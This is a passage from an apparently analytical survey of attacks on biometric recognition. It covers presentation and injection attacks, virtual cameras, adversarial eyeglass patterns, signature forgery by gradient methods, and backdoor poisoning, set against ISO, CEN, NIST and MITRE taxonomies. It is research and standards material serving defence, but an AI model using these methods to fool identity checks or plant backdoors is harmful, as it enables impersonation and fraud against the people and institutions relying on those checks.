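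Not every system needs presentation attack detection (PAD). In ISO/IEC's example, a border checkpoint that an officer watches constantly may not need it, while a cash machine that relies on biometrics alone probably does. Remote use is the hardest case, because nobody supervises the user and the user supplies the camera.

### Why the series stops at the sensor

ISO/IEC accepts that anyone, including an insider, can attack a biometric system at any point, but it restricts the 30107 series to what a person does in front of the capture device. The series does not cover changing, replacing or removing the sensor or its connection to the rest of the system. It also leaves out morphing, in which someone enrols with a picture blended from two faces so that both people match it later.

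This boundary has a practical basis, since the two kinds of attack need different experts and tests. Biometric laboratories can use fingers, masks and volunteers to study whether a material looks like skin to a sensor, while tampering with a video stream is a matter for computer security. But neither field's documents then covered the connection behind the sensor, which is point 2 of the IBM list. ISO/IEC 19792, a standard on evaluating the security of biometric systems (revised as ISO/IEC, 2025), covers recognition performance, PAD and privacy, but excludes requirements for databases and communication channels as non-biometric. A vendor could therefore pass a PAD test without anyone having examined that connection.

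### Images that no camera took

In an injection attack, the attacker feeds false data into the system behind the sensor. The system treats the data as a live picture, though nobody has held anything up to a camera. The IBM researchers pictured an attacker who breaks into the connection between an uncompromised sensor and a server. Remote identity checks made injection much easier because the applicant now owns the sensor. For example, a bank that asks a new customer for a video selfie receives whatever the customer's phone sends.

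A virtual camera is a program that presents itself to other software as a camera and supplies pictures from a file or another program. Virtual cameras have legitimate uses, such as adding effects to video calls. An app that asks the operating system for the camera may get a virtual one without detecting the substitution. Attackers can also run the app in an emulator, which imitates a phone on a computer, or alter a real phone's operating system to swap the pictures before they reach the app. ID Tech Wire's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* lists virtual cameras and emulators as common routes.

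Better PAD has made injection more attractive. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Carta explains that good liveness software easily recognises a fake shown on a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. Many liveness checks look for glare, visible pixels or the edge of a display, which an injected video lacks because no camera filmed a screen.

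MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case from China called "Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System". In a scheme that began in 2018, two people bought other people's personal details and high-resolution photographs on the black market. They used software to turn the photographs into videos of moving, blinking faces, and used altered phones to feed the videos to the face recognition service of a tax office in Shanghai. Once the service had accepted them as the people in the pictures, they set up a shell company and issued false invoices.

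ATLAS lists the proceeds as 77 million dollars. The South China Morning Post, which reported the prosecution in 2021, gave about the same sum as the value of the false invoices, which may differ from what the pair earned. The record doesn't give the number of attempts or rejections, so it shows that the attack worked against a government system but not how often. A PAD test under Part 3 would not have measured this weakness, because the fraudsters presented nothing to a working sensor.

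It is much less certain how common such attacks are. ID Tech Wire reports that many identity-verification vendors have seen an increase, but these vendors also sell the defences. In November 2024 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network warned that banks had been filing more reports since 2023 of suspected deepfakes, which are images, video or audio that AI software has made or altered to imitate someone. It listed a customer's use of a third-party webcam plugin during a live check as a warning sign. The banks' reports are better evidence because they are filed with a regulator, but they show a rise in suspected deepfakes, not the rate of injection attacks. Any count will also miss successful attacks that nobody noticed, since they look like ordinary customers to the system.

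### Testing for injection

The European standards body CEN published the technical specification *Biometric data injection attack detection*, known as CEN/TS 18099, in November 2024. Its editor, Carta, runs a laboratory that tests such products, so he has a commercial interest as well as expertise. The British edition, BSI's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, covers only the attacks labelled "Type 2" in its diagram and leaves presentation attacks to ISO/IEC 30107. The numbers 1 and 2, which separated the sensor from the channel in 2001, now also separate the two test regimes.

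The specification distinguishes the injection method, which is how the false data gets in, from the injection instrument, which is the false data itself. In the Shanghai case, the altered phones were the method and the animated photographs were the instrument. An app can defend against the method by looking for signs of a virtual camera or an emulator, and software can defend against the instrument by examining the video for traces of manipulation.

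Neither defence is enough alone. Software that looks for synthetic faces will not detect an authentic recording of Marta from an earlier session. To catch that, the system needs proof that the video is new, such as the user's response to an unpredictable instruction, which was the IBM group's answer to replay. An attacker using software that generates faces in real time may be able to follow the instruction, so the system still needs to look for traces of generation. A check on the phone avoids both problems if it works, but it runs on hardware that the attacker controls.

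The closest modern equivalent of the IBM group's sensor with a built-in secret is a protected chip in the phone that holds a cryptographic key. CEN/TS 18099 leaves evaluating cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements to others. It includes tests with genuine users, for the same reason that Part 3 requires the BPCER.

The specification lets vendors use PAD as a defence against injected material, although its laboratories do not test PAD with physical fakes. Using PAD makes sense when the injected video is a recording of a mask or a screen, because traces of the original fake are still in the picture. It helps less against a video that came directly from a face generator.

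Laboratories have begun to use the specification. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reported in June that iBeta, an established PAD tester, was offering evaluations at up to three levels of difficulty. CEN approved the specification provisionally for an initial three years, so it will need renewal or replacement in late 2027.

The intended international successor is ISO/IEC 25456. The French standards body AFNOR proposed it, and ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024) asked members to vote by 24 December of that year. After the vote succeeded, ISO gave the work to a joint group from its committees on biometrics and on information security because injection is partly a biometric problem and partly a cybersecurity one, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. The joint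 group combines expertise from two fields, neither of which had fully covered injection.

The group's first working draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) went out in April 2025 for comments by 6 June. ISO's page still listed *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* as a working draft in June 2026. In July, Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reported that experts in the European Association for Biometrics were discussing a minimum list of injection methods that every evaluation would have to cover. Such a list would make results easier to compare, but it would also open the new standard to the objection about known instruments. Biometric Update's June report gave 2027 as the planned year of publication, and the national standards bodies must still vote on the draft before then.

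## Adversarial examples and the machine-learning pipeline (2016–2019)

In 2016, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina demonstrated an attack on face recognition in which the attacker shows their own living face to an ordinary camera while wearing glasses with a printed pattern. The software then fails to recognise them or takes them for somebody else. The researchers computed the pattern from the recogniser itself, so the attacker does not need to copy somebody's trait, as with a gelatin finger. The attack also uses the system's real sensor, whereas an attack with a virtual camera bypasses it.

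### Small changes that add up

Adversarial examples come from research on deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind modern image recognition. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could create such examples by changing pictures too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make an accurate network misclassify them.

A hypothetical example shows why the attacker has to calculate the changes. Suppose a recogniser's score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 brightness values in a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture, and every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker who knows the weights raises each value with a positive weight by one level and lowers all the others by one. Every change then raises the score, by about 150 in total. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.4. Real networks are more complicated, but Sharif, Bhagavatula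 and colleagues recount a similar explanation in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), the paper on the glasses. Each unit in a network adds up its inputs, so slight changes to many inputs can produce a large change in the output.

In a real network, the attacker works out the changes from the gradient, which shows how the output would respond if each pixel became slightly brighter. In Adler's hill climbing, the attacker had to learn this by submitting one altered picture after another. The gradient covers all pixels at once, but calculating it requires the network's internal parameters.

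Sharif and colleagues first tested the easiest conditions for an attacker, allowing changes to any pixel of a face image given to a network that recognises 2,622 celebrities. Dodging, where the attacker only wants the network to misidentify the face, succeeded every time, as did impersonation, where the network must identify the face as a chosen person. The attacks changed each pixel by 1.7 units on average, but printing and scanning the altered images changed each pixel by 22.9 units on average. The attack would therefore work for someone who can feed image files into the channel behind the camera, but would probably fail for someone standing in front of it.

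### Printing the pattern

To get past a printer and a camera, the group confined the changes to the front of a pair of glasses, which covers about 6.5% of the face image. The pattern also had to work in many photographs of the wearer. If $X$ is a set of such photographs, $r$ the pattern, $f$ the network and $t$ the target person, the search for an impersonation pattern is

$$\min_r \; \sum_{x \in X} L\big(f(x+r),\,t\big) + 0.15\,\text{TV}(r) + 0.25\,\text{NPS}(r)$$

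The loss $L$ is large when the network assigns the target a low probability. $\text{TV}$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, since cameras capture abrupt changes badly. $\text{NPS}$, the non-printability score, is close to zero for colours that the printer can reproduce and higher for others. The program starts with single-colour frames and adjusts them in up to 300 steps, shifting and tilting them slightly at each step because real glasses move on the face. The researchers attached the finished print, which cost about 22 cents, to real frames.

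Three of the researchers wore the glasses in front of a camera. Sharif and colleagues had trained one network to recognise ten people and another to recognise 143, including the wearers. Both networks correctly identified about 97% of ordinary test photographs.

| Network | Wearer | Dodging succeeded | Target of impersonation | Named as target | Named as target, with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
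| 10 people | A | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | B | 97.2% | Wearer C | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | C | 80.0% | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, the system accepted an answer only if the network was at least 85% confident (90% for the larger network). At 85%, the smaller network had a FAR of zero and accepted 92% of genuine images, yet wearer B still passed as wearer C three times out of four.

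Wearer C was the only person in the smaller network's training photographs who wore glasses. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him, which made him hard to disguise with glasses. He needed larger frames, covering 10% of the image.

The test was small. The wearers stood at a fixed distance with neutral expressions in a room without outside windows, and nobody checked whether bystanders found the frames suspicious. The networks also classified each face as one of a fixed set of people, whereas the system on a door like the storeroom's compares one person with one template.

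The group also attacked Face++, a commercial service whose internals they could not see. It returns its three most likely names with confidence scores, and they used the scores to guide their search, much as Adler had. All four impersonations they tried succeeded in each of three runs, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. They tested only digital images, and the service had only ten people to choose from, so these counts are not directly comparable with the thousands of attempts that hill climbing took.

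### Being rejected and being accepted

Adler had expected evading recognition to be easier than impersonation, and the results with the glasses support this, though they include only six pairs. Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira (2019), in *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification*, tested the difference on a larger scale, using scanned signatures from four collections covering 350 signers.

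Their systems extract features from the image of a signature and pass them to a classifier trained for one signer, using five of that person's signatures and five from each of the other signers. One version takes its features from SigNet, a neural network, and the other from CLBP, a hand-designed description of texture. For each signer, the researchers picked three images that the systems had judged correctly: a genuine signature, a random forgery (another person's signature) and a skilled forgery (an imitation of the signer's). They altered the genuine signature to get it rejected and the forgeries to get them accepted.

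The table gives attack success rates against SigNet with a classifier that has curved decision boundaries. The one-step method follows the gradient once, and the many-step method follows it repeatedly to search for the smallest change that works. The last method uses only the accept-or-reject decision.

| What the attacker knows | Method | Genuine signature rejected | Random forgery accepted | Skilled forgery accepted |
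|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Many steps | 100% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Everything | One step | 98.3% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Everything | Decision only | 100% | 0% | 1.7% |
| The feature extractor, but not the training signatures | Many steps | 91.8% | 74.7% | 83.2% |
| The feature extractor, but not the training signatures | One step | 97.7% | 0% | 19.1% |
| Neither | Many steps | 9.2% | 0% | 1.7% |
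| Neither | One step | 64.4% | 0% | 1.7% |

An attacker with full knowledge and the best method can nearly always get a genuine signature rejected or a forgery accepted. With weaker methods and less knowledge, getting a forgery accepted is harder than getting a genuine signature rejected. It also takes larger changes to the image. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the many-step method needed an average error of 1.40 to get a genuine signature rejected, 3.62 to get a skilled forgery accepted and 6.55 to get a random one accepted.

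This is probably because the system accepts only a small region of inputs as Marta's. Many changes can move an input out of that region, but a forged input must fall inside it.

Hafemann and colleagues stress that signatures needed much larger changes than pictures of objects, for which earlier work reported an error of 0.004. This comparison may mix two scales, because the object-recognition method works with brightness from 0 to 1. On that scale, the error of 1.40 would be about 0.005, and the random forgeries would need roughly six times the noise of the object pictures rather than a thousand times.

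With CLBP features and the curved boundary, two methods that do not use gradients caused every genuine signature to be rejected but no forgery to be accepted. One needed an average change of about a billionth of a brightness level, and the other needed larger changes. CLBP compares each pixel with its neighbours, so in a blank background the slightest difference can probably flip the comparison. The experiments kept fractional brightness levels, but ordinary image files store whole levels, and rounding would erase so small a change.

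Hafemann and colleagues also tried two defences. After they trained SigNet to withstand worst-case changes, the many-step method could still get genuine signatures rejected, but the error it had to introduce rose from about 1.4 to 3.3. Erasing faint marks from the background cut the method's success rate from 100% to 18% with a linear classifier. With both defences, 77% of the attacks still worked, probably because attackers have to make stronger marks to fool the hardened network, and the eraser leaves those marks in place. The researchers add that an attacker who knows about the eraser can design attacks to get around it.

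### One weakness at several attack points

Hafemann and colleagues start from the 2001 list of attack points and its 2015 extension, and place adversarial examples at three stages. At capture, an attacker photographs an altered cheque for a banking app or prints noise over a signature. In the template store, an insider alters the saved signature images so that the system accepts someone else. This is harder to notice than ordinary substitution, because the altered images still look right to a clerk who inspects the database. At template update, an adaptive system learns from altered samples.

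The experiments fit the first of these places only loosely, because the researchers altered digital images after a scanner would have produced them. This is closer to point 2 of the IBM list than to point 1. The researchers acknowledge that this limits the results to services where the customer supplies the image. Someone who prints noise over a signature can add ink but not remove it, and in early trials this constraint alone raised the error by half.

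The same altered signature can enter through the sensor, the channel behind it or the database, and the IBM list numbers each route separately. The list also gives one number to attacks that work for different reasons, such as gelatin fingers and printed glasses, which both belong at point 1. Gelatin copies ridges that even a perfect feature extractor would accept, whereas the glasses work only because the network misclassifies an image of the wearer's own face. Neither attack tampers with a component, while the list's entry for the feature extractor describes a Trojan horse that replaces it.

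The signature results indicate that the attack depends mainly on the particular feature extractor. An attacker who knew the extractor, SigNet, but had to train a substitute for the final classifier got 83% of skilled forgeries accepted with the many-step method. The rate fell to 1.7% when the attacker also had to train a substitute for SigNet on other people's signatures. This low figure may understate the danger, because the many-step method stops at the smallest change that works. *Wild Patterns* argues that a real attacker has no reason to keep the change so small, and that larger changes also transfer better from one model to another.

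Biggio and Roli describe the same weakness in an experiment with a robot that recognises 28 kinds of object. The researchers made it reject any picture whose features were far from those of its training pictures. This stopped small alterations but not larger ones, which made the picture's features indistinguishable from those of the wrong object, even though the picture still looked nothing like that object to a person. No classifier that uses only the features can tell the two apart, so Biggio and Roli conclude that the fix has to include the deeper layers of the network.

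A designer who knows only where an attack enters the system would choose a defence for that location. Encryption protects the channel and access control protects the database, but neither corrects the extractor, so an attacker can switch to another route that is still open. Liveness checks would probably not stop the glasses attack, since the wearer is alive, but Sharif and colleagues did not test one. The location does affect how hard the attack is, because only an attacker in front of the camera has to overcome printing errors.

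### The pipeline view

By 2016, machine-learning researchers were drawing their own diagrams. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of attacks on machine learning and defences against them, traces data through a whole system instead of studying the learning algorithm alone. Its example is a car that recognises traffic signs. The last column of the table adds the nearest attack points on the IBM list.

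| Stage | In the car | What an attacker can do | Nearest IBM points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical input | A stop sign by the road | Alter what the camera sees | 1 |
| Digital representation | The picture and the features computed from it | Interfere with collection or processing | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Model | The network that classifies the sign | Corrupt the model | 5 |
| Output and action | The car brakes | Tamper with the result | 8 |

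Training is a second part of the attack surface. An attacker may insert false examples into the training data, change existing ones or, with enough access, alter the learning algorithm. The nearest biometric equivalents are attacks at enrolment and on stored templates.

Papernot and colleagues exclude the theft of training data from the computer that holds it from their survey because they regard it as an ordinary access-control problem. The theft of a template database, a central worry in biometrics since 2001, would therefore fall outside their scope. They do cover attackers who extract private information by querying the finished model.

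For attacks on a finished model, the survey makes a distinction that the IBM list does not. One table sorts published attacks by the attacker's knowledge of the model and access to its input. Some attackers can set the input values directly. Others can act "through pipeline only", so their changes have to survive the camera and any processing before the model. Papernot and colleagues put the printed glasses in this second group, along with an experiment by Kurakin and colleagues in which photographs of printed adversarial examples still fooled an object recogniser. The table treats the route to the input as a condition on the attacker, so the same kind of attack can appear in either group. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), by Sharif and colleagues, likewise describes its attacker as someone who could change the physical objects in a picture but not the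 picture itself.

In their survey, Papernot and colleagues discuss two methods familiar from biometrics, using examples from outside the field. They warn that learning during use makes poisoning easier, and cite Kloft and Laskov's anomaly detector, on which the Cagliari group had based its work on face templates. They also describe a hill-climbing attack by Shokri and colleagues, which starts with a random input and gradually changes it into one that a model classifies with high confidence. Shokri and colleagues use this as a step towards finding out whose records the model learned from.

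### Who credits whom

The survey's pipeline looks a good deal like the IBM diagram and the 2001 list, but the researchers' acknowledgments point to a line of descent within machine learning. Papernot and colleagues write that they expand on two earlier threat models for machine learning, one by Barreno's group and one by a team that included Papernot. Their main biometric example is the glasses, a new attack by Sharif and colleagues, who are computer-security researchers. Sharif and colleagues take their description of the attacker's knowledge from Papernot's earlier work. They review masks, photographs and make-up as earlier attacks on face recognition, but do not use numbered attack points.

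*Wild Patterns* provides stronger evidence, because Biggio and Roli knew the biometric list well from their 2015 review. They name Matsumoto's fake fingers as a precedent and reject what they call a misconception, that adversarial machine learning began with the 2014 work on deep networks by Szegedy's group. They recall that Biggio and others used gradients to evade classifiers, including neural networks, in 2013. Biggio's group wanted to test security software and Szegedy's wanted to understand what networks learn, and the two found the method independently.

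Biggio and Roli, however, say that their own classification of attacks rests on the taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues and on later extensions of it. They cite the 2015 biometric review as an example of poisoning, not as one of those extensions. They also cite attacks that rebuild faces and fingerprints by hill climbing, as examples of privacy violations. Biometrics thus supplied a precedent and several cases, but not the categories. Biggio and Roli had both worked with the numbered points, but evidently did not need them to classify attacks on machine learning in general.

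The study by Hafemann and colleagues explicitly connects biometric attack points with threat models for machine learning. It cites the 2001 paper for the attack points, Barreno's group for the axes used to classify attacks, and Biggio and Roli for a formal description of what the attacker knows. It also adapts that description to biometrics. In ordinary image recognition, a new example usually belongs to a class the model already has, but in signature verification each new user is a new class. The study therefore separates data about the person under attack from data about everyone else, because an attacker may easily collect other people's signatures and have none of the target's.

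Later work on face recognition kept the distinction between sensor and channel but dropped the numbered attack points. *FACESEC*, a 2021 framework for testing face recognition systems, sorts attacks by four properties: whether the attacker changes pixels or wears accessories, what the attacker knows about the training data and network, whether the goal is dodging or impersonation, and whether the attack is individual or universal. Its standard example of a physical attack is the eyeglass frames. Changing pixels requires access behind the camera and wearing accessories does not, so the first property separates point 1 from point 2.

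## Lifecycle taxonomies set beside the attack points (2019–2026)

FACESEC sorts attacks on a single technology, whereas NIST wanted terms that would apply to any system that learns from data. In October 2019 it released a draft, NISTIR 8269, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), which combined more than a dozen surveys of the field into one classification. NIST never finalized the draft. It withdrew it in March 2023 and replaced it with a longer document, NIST AI 100-2, whose current edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Industry also uses MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

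### How the three frameworks order attacks

Tabassi and colleagues divide attacks into two phases, "Training" and "Testing (Inference)", where inference means applying a finished model to new inputs. The Training phase contains "Data Access", where the attacker obtains training data and can use it to build a substitute model, and "Poisoning". The Testing phase contains "Evasion" and "Oracle" attacks. In an Oracle attack, the attacker queries the model and uses the outputs to infer something about the model or its training data.

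The draft also has a "Targets" axis, which follows the data through the system, from the "Physical Domain" of input sensors to the "Digital Representation", then the "Machine Learning Model", and finally the "Physical Domain" of output actions. A third axis covers the attacker's knowledge. The draft treats the consequences of an attack separately from the attack, because they also depend on the defences and may differ from what the attacker wanted. For example, an intruder who shifts Marta's template to get into the storeroom may also lock her out, even though he wanted her to notice nothing.

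NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev and colleagues, 2025) treats predictive AI, which classifies or scores its inputs, separately from generative AI, which produces text or images. A biometric recogniser is predictive. For predictive systems, the report distinguishes a "training stage", in which a model learns, from a "deployment stage", in which it makes predictions on new data. The previous edition already listed "lifecycle stages of attack" as part of its hierarchy. The stage is one of five properties that classify an attack, along with the type of system and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The index at the front groups attacks by goal, under "Availability Violations", "Integrity Violations" and "Privacy Compromises", with "Supply Chain Attacks" as a further group. Each attack has a number, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. Since June 2025, the publication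 page has carried a note about an error on page x, which holds the index for predictive AI, so some of those entries may change.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has sixteen "tactics", each naming an attacker's goal: Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, AI Model Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, AI Attack Staging, Command and Control, Exfiltration and Impact. Each tactic has a list of techniques. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry for security analysts, the tactics trace an attack from early reconnaissance to impact. The May 2026 release contained about 101 techniques and 57 case studies.

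The stages in ATLAS are therefore stages of an attack, rather than of the model's lifecycle as in the NIST documents. An intruder can go through most of the ATLAS tactics in one weekend, long after the developers finished training the model.

### The eleven points in NIST's categories

The table compares the eleven attack points listed in the Cagliari group's 2015 biometric review with the categories indexed in NIST AI 100-2. Its columns give each attack point, the attacks the review places there, and the nearest NIST category.

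| Point | Attacks in the biometric review | Nearest category in NIST AI 100-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sensor | Fake traits | Evasion |
| 2. Channel from sensor to feature extractor | Replay, hill climbing | None for replay; Black-box Evasion or Reconstruction for hill climbing |
| 3. Feature extractor | Malicious software | None, or Model Poisoning if the module was corrupt on delivery |
| 4. Channel from feature extractor to matcher | Replay, hill climbing | Same as point 2 |
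| 5. Matcher | Malicious software | None, or Model Poisoning if it is a trained model that was corrupt on delivery |
| 6. Template database | Theft, substitution, deletion | Targeted Poisoning for substitution; none for theft or deletion |
| 7. Channel from templates to matcher | Replay | None |
| 8. Final decision | Malicious software | None |
| 9. Fusion rule | Malicious software | None |
| 10. Update threshold | Malicious software | None; Targeted Poisoning for fakes that the system learns from |
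| 11. Update policy | Malicious software | Same as point 10 |

As expected, the table places sensor attacks under evasion, attacks on template updating under poisoning, and attacks on channels, module replacement and decision overrides mostly under ordinary computer security. Each of these three classifications needs a qualification.

### Fake traits filed as evasion

Vassilev and colleagues use attacks at the sensor as examples of evasion. Among real-world cases, they report that ID.me, an identity checker used by US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or showed images or videos of someone else. The figure counts the attempts that ID.me noticed, so it does not show how many succeeded.

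Apart from the printed glasses, these examples fit the definition of evasion poorly. An evasion attack produces adversarial examples, which resemble an original sample but change the model's prediction. A good mask or a gelatin finger copies the victim's trait, and the matcher correctly recognises that trait.

The difference affects which defences a reader finds. The three that NIST considers most promising against evasion are adversarial training (adding adversarial examples with correct labels to the training data), randomised smoothing (taking the model's most likely answer under random noise) and formal verification (proving properties of the network). All three aim to keep small changes to an input from altering the decision. If one of them guarantees that no change smaller than some distance $r$ can turn an accepted picture of Marta into a rejected one, the system must accept every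 picture within $r$ of it, including a picture of a sufficiently good copy. None of the three is liveness detection or any other form of presentation attack detection, which a storeroom owner worried about gelatin copies would need.

Another of NIST's examples may not involve an error by the face recogniser. US prosecutors said in 2022 that a New Jersey man had worn various wigs while verifying false driving licences through ID.me, as part of a 2.5-million-dollar unemployment fraud. If the licences carried his own picture, the software matched his face to them correctly, and the fault lay in the identity claim, which Adler had listed as a step before any biometric processing.

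Real attackers often skip the calculations common in the research literature. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. The category of adversarial examples includes both blurred logos and patterns computed from a network's gradients, so it is a poor guide to the skill an attack requires, which the biometric standards rate separately.

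### Templates as poisoned data

Substitution at point 6 closely matches targeted poisoning in NIST AI 100-2, if stored templates count as training data. In the simplest form of targeted poisoning, which requires control over labels, the attacker inserts samples carrying the target's label, and the model learns the wrong answer for them. An intruder who files his own fingerprint under Marta's name does the same. Whether this works depends on the fusion rule, as in the earlier example.

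Neither deletion nor theft has an obvious category. NIST defines data poisoning as inserting or modifying samples, which doesn't cover deletion. Its privacy attacks extract information by querying a deployed model, but someone can copy the database file without querying a model.

For points 10 and 11, the review's entry, malicious software, matches no NIST category, but the attack that the Cagliari group demonstrated does. The attacker shows the camera a series of altered faces, and the system labels each one as Marta. The attacker controls the samples but not the labels, a restriction that NIST calls a "label limit", and poisoning under it is "clean-label" poisoning. NIST AI 100-2 also describes related attacks on semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, some of which the attacker poisons. A self-updating template learns in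 much the same way, first from a few supervised enrolment images and then from whatever images the system accepts.

The closest parallel is in industrial plants, where detectors that watch for attacks on control systems often retrain on data from daily operation because a plant's normal readings drift over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector later ignores a real attack. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as availability poisoning, which covers attacks that degrade a model for everyone, but an attack that goes unnoticed looks more like an integrity violation. Biggio's group had the same difficulty classifying attacks on templates, since shifting a template can both admit the intruder and exclude the template's owner.

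These cases are hard to divide into a training stage and a deployment stage. NIST AI 100-2 places poisoning in the training stage and describes a deployed model as already trained. But when the system at the door updates Marta's template, the same picture is both a request to enter and a training sample.

### Channels, modules and decisions

Most of the remaining attacks fall outside NIST AI 100-2, which Vassilev and colleagues limit to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. They leave attacks that "more closely resemble traditional cybersecurity attacks", including those on the platform that runs the model, to existing security taxonomies. Forging the "yes" sent to the storeroom's lock is therefore out of scope because it attacks a message, even though a learned model sits upstream.

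The rule classifies attacks by method, not place, so attacks at the same biometric point can fall into different categories. Replaying a recording of Marta's finger at point 2 is a matter for ordinary security, since the model correctly recognises a genuine image, but hill climbing through the same channel is an attack on a learned model. NIST divides black-box evasion, in which the attacker sees only a model's answers, into score-based and decision-based attacks, which resemble the searches by Adler and by Rahimi and colleagues. If the attacker wants a picture of Marta instead of entry, the nearest category becomes "Reconstruction", which means inferring the content of training data, even though the channel, queries and scores may all be identical.

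The feature extractor and the matcher are partial exceptions to the expectation that replaced modules belong to ordinary security. NIST leaves out the case the IBM group imagined, in which a Trojan horse replaces the extractor in a running system. It does include model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters, and supply-chain attacks, in which a supplier adds malicious code to a model. If the storeroom's owner buys a neural network that somebody corrupted before delivery, the attack is in scope. Both attacks could have the same effect on the door, but they differ in when the corruption took place and who could have prevented it.

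ATLAS does not draw this boundary. Fourteen of its tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of methods hackers use against ordinary computer networks. Suppose an outsider wants to replace Marta's template with his own. He finds out which company supplied the reader (Reconnaissance) and buys one to learn its template format (Resource Development). He then sends the supervisor a malicious file (Initial Access), which runs on her computer (Execution) and captures her password (Credential Access). From there he moves to the database server (Lateral Movement) and swaps the template (Impact). In the biometric diagram, all of this falls under a single number, point 6. ATLAS has no separate tactic for the template, and the swap is classed as one of many ways to tamper with data.

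An ATLAS sequence resembles one row of the attack tree for the storeroom, where every step had to succeed. Blocking any one step stops the attack, so a better password policy can protect a biometric template. The tree also includes costs and alternative routes, which a list of tactics does not.

### What the biometric lists leave out

Some NIST categories in the table match none of the eleven attack points. Most of these concern the period before installation, whereas the diagram starts at the sensor of a system whose feature extractor is already trained. Vassilev and colleagues warn that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training.

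Backdoors are the most serious omission. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger to some training samples and labels them as a target class. The trained model performs normally on other inputs but assigns any input with the trigger to that class. Gu and colleagues introduced the method in 2017, using a small patch in the corner of training images. Wenger and colleagues later poisoned face recognition systems using physical objects as triggers, including sunglasses and earrings.

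In 2002, Bolle and colleagues described a similar attack, a Trojan horse that acts only under a specific condition. Their remedy, checking that the installed program is the right one, fails here because the vendor itself shipped the corrupt network. Ordinary error rates would not reveal the attack either if no impostor in the test wore the earring.

NIST AI 100-2 describes backdoor poisoning as the only kind of attack in the literature that requires control over both training data and test data. The biometric diagram shows only the last step, in which a person with a living face and no mask appears at point 1 wearing an earring that acts as the trigger. Presentation attack detection would miss this unless it was designed to check for earrings.

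Vendors often fine-tune a network that somebody else trained, adjusting only its last layers to their own data. This does not reliably remove a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite "latent" backdoors, which researchers designed to survive fine-tuning of the last few layers on clean data. Some defences try to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model, but they assume it sits in a fixed place in the image, and later attacks vary its position. Removing suspicious samples from the training set works better when the attacker has poisoned a large share of it, so attackers have reason to poison only a small share.

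The biometric lists also have no entry for model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model's parameters or structure by querying it. In these lists, the user's template is the target of theft, and the algorithm is something the attacker either knows or does not know. But in the signature experiments by Hafemann and colleagues, attackers who had to train a substitute feature extractor got almost no forgeries accepted, which shows how much a copy of the original would help. An attacker who extracts the model can also prepare an input offline, where no limit on attempts applies.

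Membership inference threatens even people who never enrolled in a biometric system. An attacker might learn, for example, that a patient's photograph was used to train a face recogniser. The definition has become stricter since 2019, when Tabassi and colleagues described the attack as testing whether data points "belong to the same distribution as the training dataset". A picture of almost any adult might pass that test without revealing anything about the person. The 2025 edition defines the attack as determining whether the data were actually in the training set. ATLAS groups the attack with theft because MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID, 2024) placed it under an existing technique for extracting information through a model's answers.

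A similar question in biometrics is whether a given person's template is on file. Marta's enrolment at the storeroom is no secret, because her colleagues can see her come and go. On a police watchlist, a person's enrolment may be the most sensitive fact in the system. The eleven points do not separate the secrecy of enrolment from the accuracy of the match, since the watchlist's answer is a correct output seen by the wrong person.

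### What the machine-learning frameworks treat thinly

The 2019 draft is closer to the biometric diagram than the 2025 edition is, because its Targets axis names input sensors and output actions. The 2025 edition replaces that axis with six attacker capabilities: control over training data, the model, test data, labels and source code, and the ability to query the model. One of these, "testing data control", covers both holding a mask up to the camera and feeding a video into the channel behind it. Biometric standards bodies found these two attacks different enough to need separate documents, laboratories and expert groups.

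Vassilev and colleagues discuss attacks that have to work in the physical world and give examples of why this is hard. Stickers on a road sign have to survive changes of distance, angle and lighting, and a pattern meant to fool an object detector has to work wherever and at whatever size the detector looks for the object. But they treat these as properties of the attacker's pattern and say little about the sensor, although early tests with silicone fingers had shown how much depends on the type of sensor.

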